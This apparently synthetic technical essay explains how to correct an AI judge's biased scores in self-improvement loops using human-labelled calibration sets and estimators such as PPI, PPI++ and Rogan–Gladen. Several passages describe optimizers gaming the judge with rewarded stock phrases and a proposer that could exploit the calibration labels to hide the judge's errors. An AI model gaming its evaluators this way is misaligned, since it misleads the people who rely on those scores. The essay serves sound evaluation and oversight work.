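# Correcting an AI judge's scores with human labels inside a self-improvement loop

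## How the loop uses a judge, and why its errors matter

A self-improving AI system helps produce its own next version. It may change the instructions that steer a language model, the tools and code around the model, or the model's own weights. The loop then needs a way to decide whether the new version is better than the old one. A loop that tries dozens of versions on thousands of tasks produces far more output than human experts can read, so developers often have another learned model score it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on such systems, found that the reliability of this scoring step limits every family of methods it examined.

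Some of the scoring model's errors average out over many tasks, but others shift scores in the same direction every time, which is a problem for a loop that keeps whatever scores well. The usual statistical remedy is to have humans label a sample of the same outputs, use those labels to estimate the error in the scores, and subtract it before making any decisions.

### One turn of the loop

The version currently in use is called the incumbent. In each turn of the loop, a proposer writes a modified version of the incumbent, called the candidate. The proposer is usually a language model with access to some of the incumbent's recent failures. The candidate works through a set of tasks, and a judge, a learned model used in place of human graders, scores each output. A rule called the acceptance gate then either makes the candidate the new incumbent or discards it.

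In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) built a loop of this kind for an agent that shops in WebShop, a simulated online store where it must find a product that fits a written request. Each round, a code-writing model rewrites the agent's program, every rewrite runs on all the target tasks, and a judge with frozen code scores the runs. A rewrite replaces the current program only if its average judge score is higher. OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a how-to guide for developers, describes a looser loop for summarising pharmaceutical documents. One of its four graders is a language model, and the loop rewrites the prompt until the combined score passes a threshold such as 0.8 or the retries run out. A prompt that passes becomes the new baseline. Passing the threshold shows that the graders rated the prompt good enough, but not that it is better than the one it replaces.

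For that, both versions have to work on the same tasks. The paired gain is the average difference between their scores, which Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, write as

$$\hat{\Delta}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[r(\text{candidate},x_i)-r(\text{incumbent},x_i)\right]$$

where $r$ is the score on task $x_i$ and $n$ is the number of tasks. With pass-or-fail scores, a task on which both versions pass or both fail adds nothing to the sum. Only the tasks where they differ count.

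Take a loop with 2,000 tasks. The judge passes the incumbent on 1,400 of them and the candidate on 1,520:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 1,210 | 190 |
| Incumbent fails | 310 | 290 |

The candidate wins 310 tasks that the incumbent loses, and loses 190 that the incumbent wins. The difference is 120 tasks out of 2,000, an apparent gain of 6 percentage points. A loop that follows the common rule of keeping any candidate whose score rose would install it at once. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) criticises this rule.

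### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Part of any measured gain is luck in which tasks were drawn. For a single candidate on fresh tasks, Hu and Tang give the variance of the paired gain as the share of tasks on which the versions differ, minus the square of the gain, all divided by the number of tasks. Here the variance is (0.25 − 0.0036)/2,000, and its square root, the standard error, is about 1.1 points. The 6-point gain is more than five times the standard error, so the judge would almost certainly score the candidate higher again on another 2,000 tasks of the same kind.

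More tasks reduce this random error, and Hu and Tang's experiments show how much it matters when tasks are few. Their loops let language models rewrite their own instructions, and they scored the results against known answers rather than with a learned judge. When the loops had 16 tasks to choose with, the measured gain from changes accepted in the first round exceeded the gain on 600 held-out tasks by 9.1 points on average. The excess fell to 3.2 points with 64 tasks and 0.1 with 256.

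A learned judge adds an error that scoring more tasks does not reduce. The discrepancy on an output is the judge's score minus the score a human would give, and the bias is the average discrepancy over all the outputs of interest. If the judge is lenient by 5 points on average, scoring 20,000 tasks instead of 2,000 makes the estimate more precise, but it will still be 5 points too high on average.

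Averaging repeated scores from the judge doesn't fix this either, though it helps a little. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* ("verifier" is their word for a judge), using pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same tasks from Terminal-Bench V2, a test of agents that work at a command line. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the successful attempt the higher score in 74.7% of pairs with one evaluation and in 77.5% with the average of sixteen, so the extra evaluations removed about one error in nine. Averaging reduces the score's variance in proportion to the number of evaluations but doesn't change its bias. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing gains to correlated biases on the harder examples, where the judge tends to repeat its mistake.

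Repeated judging can increase the share of wrong answers that are accepted. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) drew each call's verdict at random from those of eight language-model judges and took the majority vote across calls. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A wrong answer accepted by exactly six has a 75% chance of passing on a single call and about a 95% chance on a majority vote of nine, because voting amplifies the judges' majority view. Across all the wrong answers, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Without correct answers to check against, a developer can't tell whether more calls will reduce these errors or add to them.

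Adding a second judge helps least when the models are similar, because they tend to make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors in homogeneous juries of Qwen3 models, so a second vote adds almost no information. Different judges disagree persistently. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, running one judge ten times on the same output gave scores with a standard deviation of around 0.05, while the spread between three different judges was two to four times as large. This doesn't show which judge is closest to human opinion, but it does mean that at least one of them is biased.

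Some well-known causes of a judge's errors, listed in *CyclicJudge* (2026), are preferences for an answer's position, its length and the judge's own writing. Better models reduce these effects but don't remove them. In *When the Judge Changes*, MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places. Judges can also miss serious faults. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on loops in production, describes a judge that gave a software library 4 out of 5 although it contained passwords in plain text and silently discarded every error. The judge praised the error handling as defensive. In another case, it gave 4 for robustness to a service that leaked memory until it crashed, while the human expert gave 1.

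A biased judge can still be useful, because the gate uses only the difference between two versions' scores. If the judge scores both versions 5 points too high, the errors cancel. Bias does damage when it differs between the candidate and the incumbent. In one WebShop comparison, Teng and colleagues used a fixed-rubric judge whose scores differed from the true reward by 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program it selected was still only 0.008 worse than the best one the search generated.

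### What selection does to bias

Unlike a one-off evaluation, a loop tends to make that difference large. Suppose a proposer writes ten candidates that are exactly as good as the incumbent, and the judge scores them on so many tasks that random error is negligible. Their scores will still differ, because the judge overrates some styles of output more than others. The gate picks the candidate with the highest score, which is the one the judge overrates most. The next round starts from that candidate, and if the proposer reads the judge's comments, its new candidates will lean further toward the style the judge overrates.

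Wahi saw this happen in a contract-review system. The optimizer began wrapping every explanation in stock phrases that the judge rewarded. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects didn't change. This is one incident from one developer's systems, so it doesn't show how often this happens. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns of the same pattern when an agent keeps revising a paper to improve its score from a judge in the same model family.

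Better-controlled evidence comes from a simpler kind of search, in which a model makes several attempts at a problem and keeps one that the checker accepts. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts re-examined accepted solutions to mathematics problems. When two attempts were enough to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, 28% of the accepted ones were wrong. The share was 35% when it took three or four attempts, and 49% when it took five to eight. A model that keeps failing a problem probably can't solve it, so when an attempt finally passes, it is more likely that the checker made a mistake. Rao and colleagues were selecting single answers as training data, not whole versions of a system, but much the same reasoning applies to a proposer that tries many candidates before one passes.

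The judge also accepts some wrong answers. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, define the blind-spot rate as the share of a system's wrong answers that the judge accepts. They measured it on mathematics problems with known answers, which they hid from the judge. With the same judge throughout, the rate rose from 0.12 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.55 for one with 14 billion, and it stayed near that level at 32 billion. More capable models make more convincing mistakes, so the judge may become less reliable as a self-improving system gets better at its task.

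A stronger judge helps. On harder problems, replacing the cheap judge with either of two stronger ones cut the rate from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.09. But one of them rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it also rejected some correct answers.

If a system gets a fraction $q$ of its answers wrong and the judge's blind-spot rate is $\beta$, the judge catches errors in $q(1-\beta)$ of all answers and misses them in $q\beta$. A loop that learns from the judge's rejections works directly only on the errors the judge catches. The missed errors remain after each round unless general improvement happens to fix some of them, and the judge's scores cannot reveal them. When Rajput and colleagues retrained a small model on corrected versions of its rejected answers, the error rate computed by the judge stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. That was a single training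 run, and the retraining made the model worse, so it shows how badly a judge can miss a decline, but it is not evidence that a working loop will get stuck. For that claim, they offer a theoretical argument and a simulation in which the true error rate fell from 33% and levelled off at 25% while the judge's figure was about 5%.

A loop can still succeed with an imperfect judge. In five WebShop runs of forty rounds each, the average true reward of programs that started from scratch rose from 0.32 to 0.78, and it held up on tasks the loop had never seen. Teng and colleagues had first tuned the judge on clothing purchases with known rewards, and the shop's scoring rule stayed the same when they moved on to other goods. They also knew the true rewards, so they could check afterwards whether the programs had improved. A developer who had only the judge's scores would have seen them rise whether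 or not the programs had improved.

### What the 6 points could be

The judge's 4,000 verdicts alone likewise can't show whether the candidate with 1,520 passes is better than the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent gets 60% of its tasks right, and the judge passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The judge will then pass 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% of the incumbent's outputs, which is the 1,400 in the table. If the candidate is also right 60% of the time, but its mistakes are plausible enough to raise the blind-spot rate to 0.55, its pass rate will be the observed 76% without any improvement in accuracy. But the candidate could also be much better than its pass rate suggests. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, each extra point of true accuracy adds only half a point to the pass rate, so the 6-point increase reflects a real gain of 12 points.

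Telling them apart takes human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls a human-labelled calibration set essential because it makes bias correction possible. People score a sample of the outputs that the judge has already scored, and the average discrepancy is used to correct the 6-point gain. Because the sample is limited, the corrected gain has its own uncertainty, usually a good deal more than 1.1 points. The developer has to measure that uncertainty before the gate can test whether the corrected gain is distinguishable from zero. The correction can also become outdated, since the next candidate will write different outputs and the judge may be updated, and this can happen without any visible change in the judge's scores.

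## Building the human-labelled calibration set

For a choice between two versions, people should score both versions' outputs on the same tasks. Each labelled task then gives one discrepancy in the gain, which Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, defines as the judge's difference between the versions minus the difference under a reference procedure, here human raters:

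$$w_i=\left(J_i^{\text{cand}}-J_i^{\text{inc}}\right)-\left(H_i^{\text{cand}}-H_i^{\text{inc}}\right)$$

$J$ is the judge's score and $H$ is the human score for the candidate's or the incumbent's output on task $i$. With pass-or-fail scores, $w_i$ is a whole number from −2 to 2. It is 2 when the judge passes only the candidate's output and the raters pass only the incumbent's. When the judge wrongly passes both outputs, the two mistakes cancel and $w_i$ is 0.

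Suppose the developer can label 200 of the 2,000 tasks, which means 400 outputs. Drawing all 200 from the 500 tasks on which the judge's verdicts differ could miss part of the true gain. Only those 500 tasks count towards the 6 points, but on some of the 1,210 tasks where the judge passed both outputs, only one may be right.

### Why an old accuracy figure won't do

If a developer already knows how often the judge agreed with humans on a benchmark, say 85% of the time, that figure measures how well it scored other systems' outputs. Rajput and colleagues found that a judge's error rate depends on which system it is scoring. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three judges assess code patches that 35 configurations of one coding agent had written for the same 250 software issues, and compared the verdicts with automated test results. One of the judges, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between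 2% and 69% of the patches that failed the tests, depending on the configuration.

Li also tested whether error rates measured on one version could be used to correct the next version's score. Across 20 pairs of successive versions, this correction raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5 and increased the error in 59 of 60 cases. One reason is that the correction divides by Youden's J, the judge's true-positive rate plus its true-negative rate minus one. J was typically 0.19 to 0.38, so the division multiplied any mismatch by about three to five. Weak judges explain only part of the increase. In simulations with judges whose error rates did not depend on the version, the correction made the error 1.7 times as large on average, compared with 5.2 times for the real judges.

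Correcting two models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates can reverse their ranking. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The shared correction put Gemma 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with the other. Fiedler then used labels from each model's own answers with PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference that combines human labels with many judge scores and gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. This put Gemma ahead by 14.9 and 13.7 points, about three times the true gap. Both judges were close to guessing on Gemma's answers. Labelling answers from both versions removes one large source of error, but it can't make a nearly uninformative judge useful.

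### Drawing the tasks

The safest default is to draw tasks at random from the population the claim is about. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on choosing items for human annotation, describes random selection as the usual practice in bias correction. If the claim concerns the 2,000 tasks, each gets a one-in-ten chance of entering the calibration set. If it concerns next month's user requests, the 2,000 tasks must resemble those requests, because a set built from bug reports would only show how the judge scores bug reports.

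If the judge makes the same mistake throughout a user session, 20 sessions of ten tasks each hold little more information than 20 independent tasks would. Treating them as 200 independent tasks makes the bias estimate look more precise than it is. Lonkar therefore recommends sampling dependent tasks together, for example by drawing whole users or sessions. In the analysis of customer-service agents that had attempted every task four times, Li similarly resampled whole tasks instead of single conversations.

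Developers often want to send raters the cases where the judge is unsure, since that is where they expect mistakes. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of errors in automated text annotation, includes a simple version of this strategy, which labels only the items with the lowest model confidence. Without an adjustment, this distorts the bias estimate. Say the judge is unsure on 400 of the 2,000 tasks and overstates the candidate's gain there by 12 points on average, but by only 2 points on the other 1,600. The bias over all the tasks is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 points, so the true gain is 2 points. Leaving aside sampling noise, four ways of using 200 labelled tasks give these results:

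| How the developer uses the labels | Unsure tasks labelled | Confident tasks labelled | Estimated bias | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 40 | 160 | 4 | 2 |
| Only unsure tasks | 200 | 0 | 12 | −6 |
| Half and half, plain average | 100 | 100 | 7 | −1 |
| Half and half, reweighted | 100 | 100 | 4 | 2 |

In the last row, each unsure task had a 1 in 4 chance of selection and each confident task a 1 in 16 chance. A labelled unsure task therefore stands for 4 tasks and a labelled confident one for 16. In general, the estimate divides each discrepancy by its task's selection probability $\pi_i$, as in the formula that *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) gives for this kind of sampling:

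$$\hat{b}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}\frac{w_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks in the pool. The developer has to record these probabilities when drawing the sample. No weighting can repair the second row, because the confident tasks had no chance of selection.

Statisticians call the weighted approach active statistical inference (ASI). In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) describe its implementation in their open-source Python library, GLIDE, which selects each item for labelling with probability proportional to the judge's uncertainty about it. In the simulations in GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of ASI for Mean Estimation*, the method used labels for about 200 of 4,400 items, and its 90% intervals contained the true average about 90% of the time, however weak the judge was. Intervals based on the judge alone almost never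 contained it. But the simulated sampler used each item's true uncertainty, which a developer has to estimate.

Active sampling based on a real judge's stated confidence was only slightly better than random sampling. Martinon and colleagues tested several methods on R-Judge, a set of 568 agent conversations with expert labels for safety risks, where the judge overstated the share of risky conversations by about 13 points. With 100 labels, the 90% interval was 16.4 points wide using the labels alone and 13.7 points wide with random sampling and PPI++. Active sampling reduced the width to 13.5 points, and drawing a set number of conversations from each of the five application areas reduced it to 13.1. These intervals are for a single average rather than a difference between two versions.

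To estimate differences, Li tried oversampling the tasks on which the judge's two verdicts disagreed. With 80 labelled coding tasks, the average interval was 15.0 points wide, compared with 14.2 for random draws analysed with PPI++. Random draws also gave narrower intervals on a set of web-agent tasks with expert labels. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make active sampling worse still, with noisy estimates and wide intervals. If the judge is confidently wrong on a task that had a 1 in 160 chance of selection, that one label is weighted as 160 tasks and moves the estimated bias in the example by 8 points. A random draw is the better choice unless a developer has good evidence that the judge's confidence tracks its errors.

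### Splitting labels between right and wrong outputs

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a different way to save labels, for corrections that use the judge's two error rates. Right outputs show how often the judge fails a right answer, and wrong outputs show how often it passes a wrong one. The two rates rarely contribute equally to the uncertainty of the corrected score. The procedure starts with a small pilot, for example ten outputs of each kind, and divides the rest of the budget according to

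$$\frac{m_{\text{wrong}}}{m_{\text{right}}}\approx\left(\frac{1}{\hat{p}}-1\right)\sqrt{\kappa}$$

where $m$ is the number of labelled outputs of each kind, $\hat{p}$ is the share of all outputs that the judge passes, and $\kappa$ is its error rate on wrong outputs divided by its error rate on right ones.

For a judge that errs on 30% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones and passes half of all outputs, the rule splits 200 labels into 127 wrong outputs and 73 right ones. If the judge has scored so many outputs that only the human labels limit precision, this split makes the confidence interval about 8% shorter than 100 of each would, according to the paper's variance formula. An equal split would need about 237 labels to match it. In the paper's simulations with 200 and 500 labels, the rule also gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

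The saving is smaller than it looks, because few developers would start from an equal split. In this example a third of the outputs are right, so a random draw of 200 would contain about 133 wrong and 67 right, and would be just as precise. Filling a quota is also awkward, because nobody knows which outputs are wrong until someone labels them. The rule is also meant for estimating one version's accuracy, and selecting outputs by label breaks up the pairs needed to compare versions. A plain average of the discrepancies would then reflect the chosen mix of right and wrong outputs instead of the real one.

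### What the raters do

The correction treats the human labels as the target, so the developer has to define them as carefully as the judge's prompt. Lonkar asks for a rubric, a blinding procedure and a sampling plan, all fixed before anyone looks at the results.

A written rubric has to specify whether breaking a procedural rule counts as a failure. In Li's customer-service tests, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of one agent's successful conversations, and in nearly a third of those cases it cited a rule against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The benchmark's reward depends only on the final state of the database, so it doesn't penalize breaches of that rule. If the rubric doesn't cover such breaches, raters will decide for themselves, and the discrepancy between their labels and the judge's scores will reflect both the judge's mistakes and disagreement about the criteria.

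Raters should not know which version produced an output, since someone who expects the new version to be better may score it more generously. Removing version names and shuffling the outputs helps, although a candidate with a distinctive style may still be recognisable. Raters shouldn't see the judge's score either. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of language models' biases in international conflicts, showed annotators an earlier judge's assessment, which they could agree with, so it describes its labels as LLM-assisted and human-verified. In a calibration set, raters who accepted the judge's mistakes would hide part of the error that the labels are supposed to reveal. If they accepted a quarter of its mistakes of every kind, a bias of 4 points would look like 3.

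Even careful raters disagree. Two experts who labelled the same 84 web-agent runs in Li's data agreed on 89.3% of them. On the other nine, at least one expert was wrong or the rubric was unclear. A common solution is to have two people label each output independently and a third settle the differences. The developer should still report how often the first two disagreed, because the final labels don't show it. The main statistical methods don't account for this disagreement. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that raters agree or that a fixed procedure has resolved their differences, and Martinon and colleagues leave disagreement between raters to future versions of GLIDE.

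Errors in the reference tend to fall on the items that matter most for the bias estimate, those where the judge and the reference disagree. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, re-examine a sample of patches with access to the maintainers' own fix. It disputed the test result for 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted and 49% of the passing patches that most judges had rejected, but only 3% of the patches where the judges and the tests agreed. GPT-5.5 may share some of the judges' mistakes, so these are not reliable error rates for the tests. Rechecking only the human labels that conflict with the judge would bias the calibration set, because every change would move a label towards the judge, while mistakes that raters and judge share would stay. It is safer to recheck the items on which raters disagree with each other.

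Random slips by raters mostly make the bias estimate noisier. Preferences that the raters share are worse, since more labels don't remove them. If the raters overrate long answers as the judge does, their labels will differ little from the judge's scores on those answers, and the correction will leave the judge's preference in place. So Lonkar's guarantee applies only to the score that the stated human procedure would give.

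### Keeping the labels from the proposer

The proposer needs some data to learn from, including failed tasks and perhaps human comments on them. Lonkar calls this the development data and keeps it apart from the audit data, the tasks on which the developer finally compares the candidate with the incumbent. The developer freezes the candidate before drawing the audit tasks and the calibration sample. In the running example the 2,000 tasks are the audit data, and the 200 labelled ones among them are the calibration set. (Lonkar draws the two samples independently, whereas the overlap here has to enter the calculation of uncertainty.)

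If the proposer could see the calibration set, it could write a candidate that handles those 200 tasks well. The judge would then make few errors scoring the candidate's outputs on them, and the measured bias could fall to zero while the judge still overstated the gain by 4 points on the other 1,800 tasks. The proposer could also learn from the human labels which mistakes the judge tends to miss, and exploit them in its next candidates.

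If the proposer saw the audit tasks, its candidates would overfit to them. Human labels on those tasks could not correct this, because the candidates really would be better on them, just not on others. The same problem arises if the proposer revises a rejected candidate after reading its audit results, so Lonkar requires a fresh sample for the revised version or a method that accounts for the reuse. Even an accept or reject decision gives the proposer a little information, which adds up over many rounds. Lonkar suggests logging which candidate used which audit tasks and whether any result reached the proposer.

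The labels used to adjust the judge's prompt also need to be separate from those used to measure the judge's bias. If a developer adjusts the prompt until the judge agrees with a set of labels, measuring bias on those same labels will underestimate it. *Poli-Bias* revised its judge prompt on one set of human-verified labels, then measured the judge's agreement on 179 held-out pairs of responses.

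## Estimating the bias and correcting the score

With human scores for 200 of the 2,000 tasks, the developer can compare the judge's verdicts on each pair of outputs with the raters'. Suppose the comparison comes out like this:

| | Raters pass only the candidate | Raters pass both or neither | Raters pass only the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes only the candidate | 15 | 16 | 0 |
| Judge passes both or neither | 7 | 135 | 8 |
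| Judge passes only the incumbent | 0 | 9 | 10 |

The judge and the raters agree on the difference between the versions for the 160 tasks along the diagonal. The judge overstates the candidate's gain by one pass on each of 24 tasks (16 + 8) and understates it by one pass on each of 16 (7 + 9). On average, it overstates the gain by (24 − 16)/200, or 4 points. The judge measured a gain of 6 points over all 2,000 tasks, so the corrected gain is 6 − 4 = 2 points.

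Errors in opposite directions cancel in this calculation. A judge that overstated the gain on 20 tasks and understated it by the same amount on 20 others would have an estimated bias of zero despite making 40 mistakes. A small estimated bias therefore doesn't show that a judge is accurate, and the mistakes that cancel still make the corrected gain less certain.

### Why the subtraction works

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this correction as a general way for scientists to use machine predictions alongside a small set of real measurements. They call the average discrepancy the rectifier. Survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator. For the paired gain it is

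$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{PPI}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}(g_i-h_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the judge's difference between the versions on task $i$, $h_i$ is the raters' difference, $N$ is 2,000 and $n$ is 200. The term in brackets is the discrepancy $w_i$ from the previous section.

The proof that this is unbiased takes two lines. Let $\mu_g$ and $\mu_h$ be the average gains that the judge and the raters would find over the whole population of tasks. The first sum has expected value $\mu_g$. If the labelled tasks are a random draw from the same population, the second has expected value $\mu_g-\mu_h$, and so

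$$E[\hat{\Delta}_{\text{PPI}}]=\mu_g-(\mu_g-\mu_h)=\mu_h$$

The argument doesn't depend on the judge's quality. Even if the judge tossed a coin or always passed the longer answer, its scores would cancel out in the same way. But "unbiased" means only that the estimate is right on average over many possible draws of 200 tasks, and the estimate from any single draw can miss the true gain by several points.

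The proof requires that the judge be fixed independently of the labels and that both sums describe the same population. Suppose the labels came from other tasks, on which the judge overstated the gain by only 1 point. The developer would subtract 1 point instead of 4 and report a gain of 5 points, and collecting more labels from those tasks would not reveal the mistake.

### Giving the judge less weight

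The raters' labels already provide an unbiased estimate by themselves. On the 200 tasks they preferred the candidate 22 times and the incumbent 18 times, a gain of 2 points. Rearranging the formula shows what the judge adds:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{PPI}}=\bar{h}_{\text{labelled}}+\left(\bar{g}_{\text{all}}-\bar{g}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

The bracketed term adjusts for chance differences between the labelled tasks and the full pool. In the example, the judge's scores show a gain of 6 points on the labelled tasks (31 wins and 19 losses) and 6 points on all 2,000, so the adjustment is zero. With a different draw, the gain on the labelled tasks might have been 8 points by the judge's scores and 4 by the raters'. The judge's 8 points, compared with its 6 on the pool, would suggest that the labelled tasks favoured the candidate by 2 points more than the pool does, so PPI would lower the estimate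 from 4 points to 2.

A full adjustment makes sense only if the raters' differences move one for one with the judge's. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the bracket by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\lambda}=\bar{h}_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\left(\bar{g}_{\text{all}}-\bar{g}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the human labels alone. The bracket is zero on average, so any weight chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and the developer is free to pick the one with the smallest variance:

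$$\lambda^*=\frac{\text{Cov}(g,h)}{\text{Var}(g)}$$

This weight is the slope of the line that best predicts the raters' difference from the judge's difference. (The published formula also divides by one plus the ratio of labelled to unlabelled tasks, because its judge average covers only the unlabelled tasks.) From the table, the covariance is 25/200 − 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.124 and the variance is 50/200 − 0.06² = 0.246. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a weight of about 0.5. For the luckier draw, the same weight would lower the estimate from 4 to 3 instead of 2.

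In this example, plain PPI has almost exactly the same variance as the human labels alone, because the judge's mistakes add as much noise as its extra scores remove. At half weight, the variance is about 28% lower.

When the judge is uninformative, the covariance and the weight are both close to zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 unlabelled items and three levels of noise in the predictions. PPI++ performed like plain PPI when the noise was low and like using the labels alone when it was high. At the middle level, it clearly beat both.

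PPI++ is sure to improve on the labels alone only when labels are plentiful, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch*, although the PPI++ paper says it always does. The developer has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same few labels, and a poor estimate can add more error than the judge removes. For normally distributed scores and a very large unlabelled pool, PPI++ with $n$ labels beats the labels alone only if the correlation between judge and human scores exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 200. The correlation in the example is 0.56, well above both, but the developer could only estimate it from the labels.

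Using the same labels to choose $\lambda$ and to estimate the gain also introduces a small bias and tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. The developer can remedy this with cross-fitting, which means splitting the labels in half, choosing $\lambda$ on one half and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. Because each $\lambda$ is chosen from half as many labels, the required correlation rises to 0.35 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 200.

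A small set of human labels can still work when the judge is reasonably accurate. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) used PPI++ on a public product-search benchmark to estimate what share of the top four results were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries to 30 human-labelled queries cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. Claude 3 Haiku cut it to 3.86 at a twelfth of the cost. About 3,000 judged queries worked nearly as well as 60,000, and beyond that point the small number of human labels limited the precision.

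### Correcting from the judge's error rates

An older method models the judge's errors. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to language-model judges. It estimates the accuracy of one version at a time and needs pass-or-fail scores.

Let $\theta$ be the share of a version's outputs that are right. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of right outputs that it passes, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of wrong outputs that it fails. The outputs it passes are a mixture of right ones and wrong ones, so its pass rate is

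$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)=(1-q_0)+\theta\,(q_0+q_1-1)$$

Solving for the accuracy gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{RG}}=\frac{\hat{p}-(1-\hat{q}_0)}{\hat{q}_1-(1-\hat{q}_0)}$$

The denominator is Youden's J, the judge's pass rate on right outputs minus its pass rate on wrong ones. In the equation for the pass rate, raising accuracy from 0 to 100% raises the pass rate only from $1-q_0$ to $q_1$, a difference of J. Each extra point of accuracy therefore adds J points to the pass rate, so the estimator divides by J to reverse this scaling.

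The first section's judge passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so J is 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5. The candidate's pass rate of 76% then corresponds to an accuracy of (0.76 − 0.40)/0.5 = 72%. If the judge instead passes 55% of the candidate's wrong answers, J is 0.35 and the accuracy is (0.76 − 0.55)/0.35 = 60%.

Even if a judge's error rates stay fixed, its bias changes as the system it scores improves. This judge overstates the score by 10 points when the system's accuracy is 60%, but by only 4 points at 72%. At 80% the judge would be right on average, and above that it would understate the score, because it would wrongly fail more answers than it wrongly passed.

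J is also a better summary of a judge than plain accuracy. If 90% of outputs are right, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate, but its J is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for choosing judges because it doesn't depend on the mix of right and wrong outputs, and because it measures how much of a true difference between models appears in the judge's scores.

Li's tests showed that dividing by a small J also magnifies errors in the estimated rates. The formula can return impossible values too. With the judge above, a version with a pass rate of 35% would get a corrected accuracy of −10%. In Fiedler's biology test, one judge's J on Gemma's answers was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the data could not establish that the denominator was positive.

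With few labels the estimator is also biased, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. For a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calculates roughly how many labels make this bias smaller than the raw score's, whatever share of the outputs is actually right. A judge that is correct 70% of the time needs about 9 labels, and one that is correct 55% of the time needs about 110. These figures cover only bias, and the variance can stay large even with many more labels than it takes to remove the bias. In some conditions the corrected score has a larger typical error than the raw one, which epidemiologists have known since at least 2003.

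### Which correction has the smaller variance

A developer with a random calibration set can use either PPI or Rogan–Gladen, since both work with the same labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that in large samples PPI has the smaller variance for every judge that is better than chance, except a perfect judge, for which the variances are equal. Rogan–Gladen uses the labels to estimate the judge's error rates, but it ignores the share of outputs that raters call right, which in a random sample is itself an estimate of the accuracy.

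These methods can differ greatly in precision. Suppose a version is right 60% of the time, the judge has a J of 0.5, and humans label 200 of 2,000 outputs. According to the paper's formulas, plain PPI has 97% of the variance of the human labels alone, and PPI++ has 74%. Rogan–Gladen has 289%, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by using the human labels alone.

Chen and colleagues also asked how much improvement is still possible. An estimator is efficient if no well-behaved alternative has a smaller variance in large samples under the same assumptions. The efficient estimator here replaces each verdict with the average human score among outputs that received that verdict, then corrects for any remaining discrepancy. For the version above, 77% of the passed outputs and 20% of the failed ones are right, so the developer would count a pass as 0.77 and a fail as 0.20.

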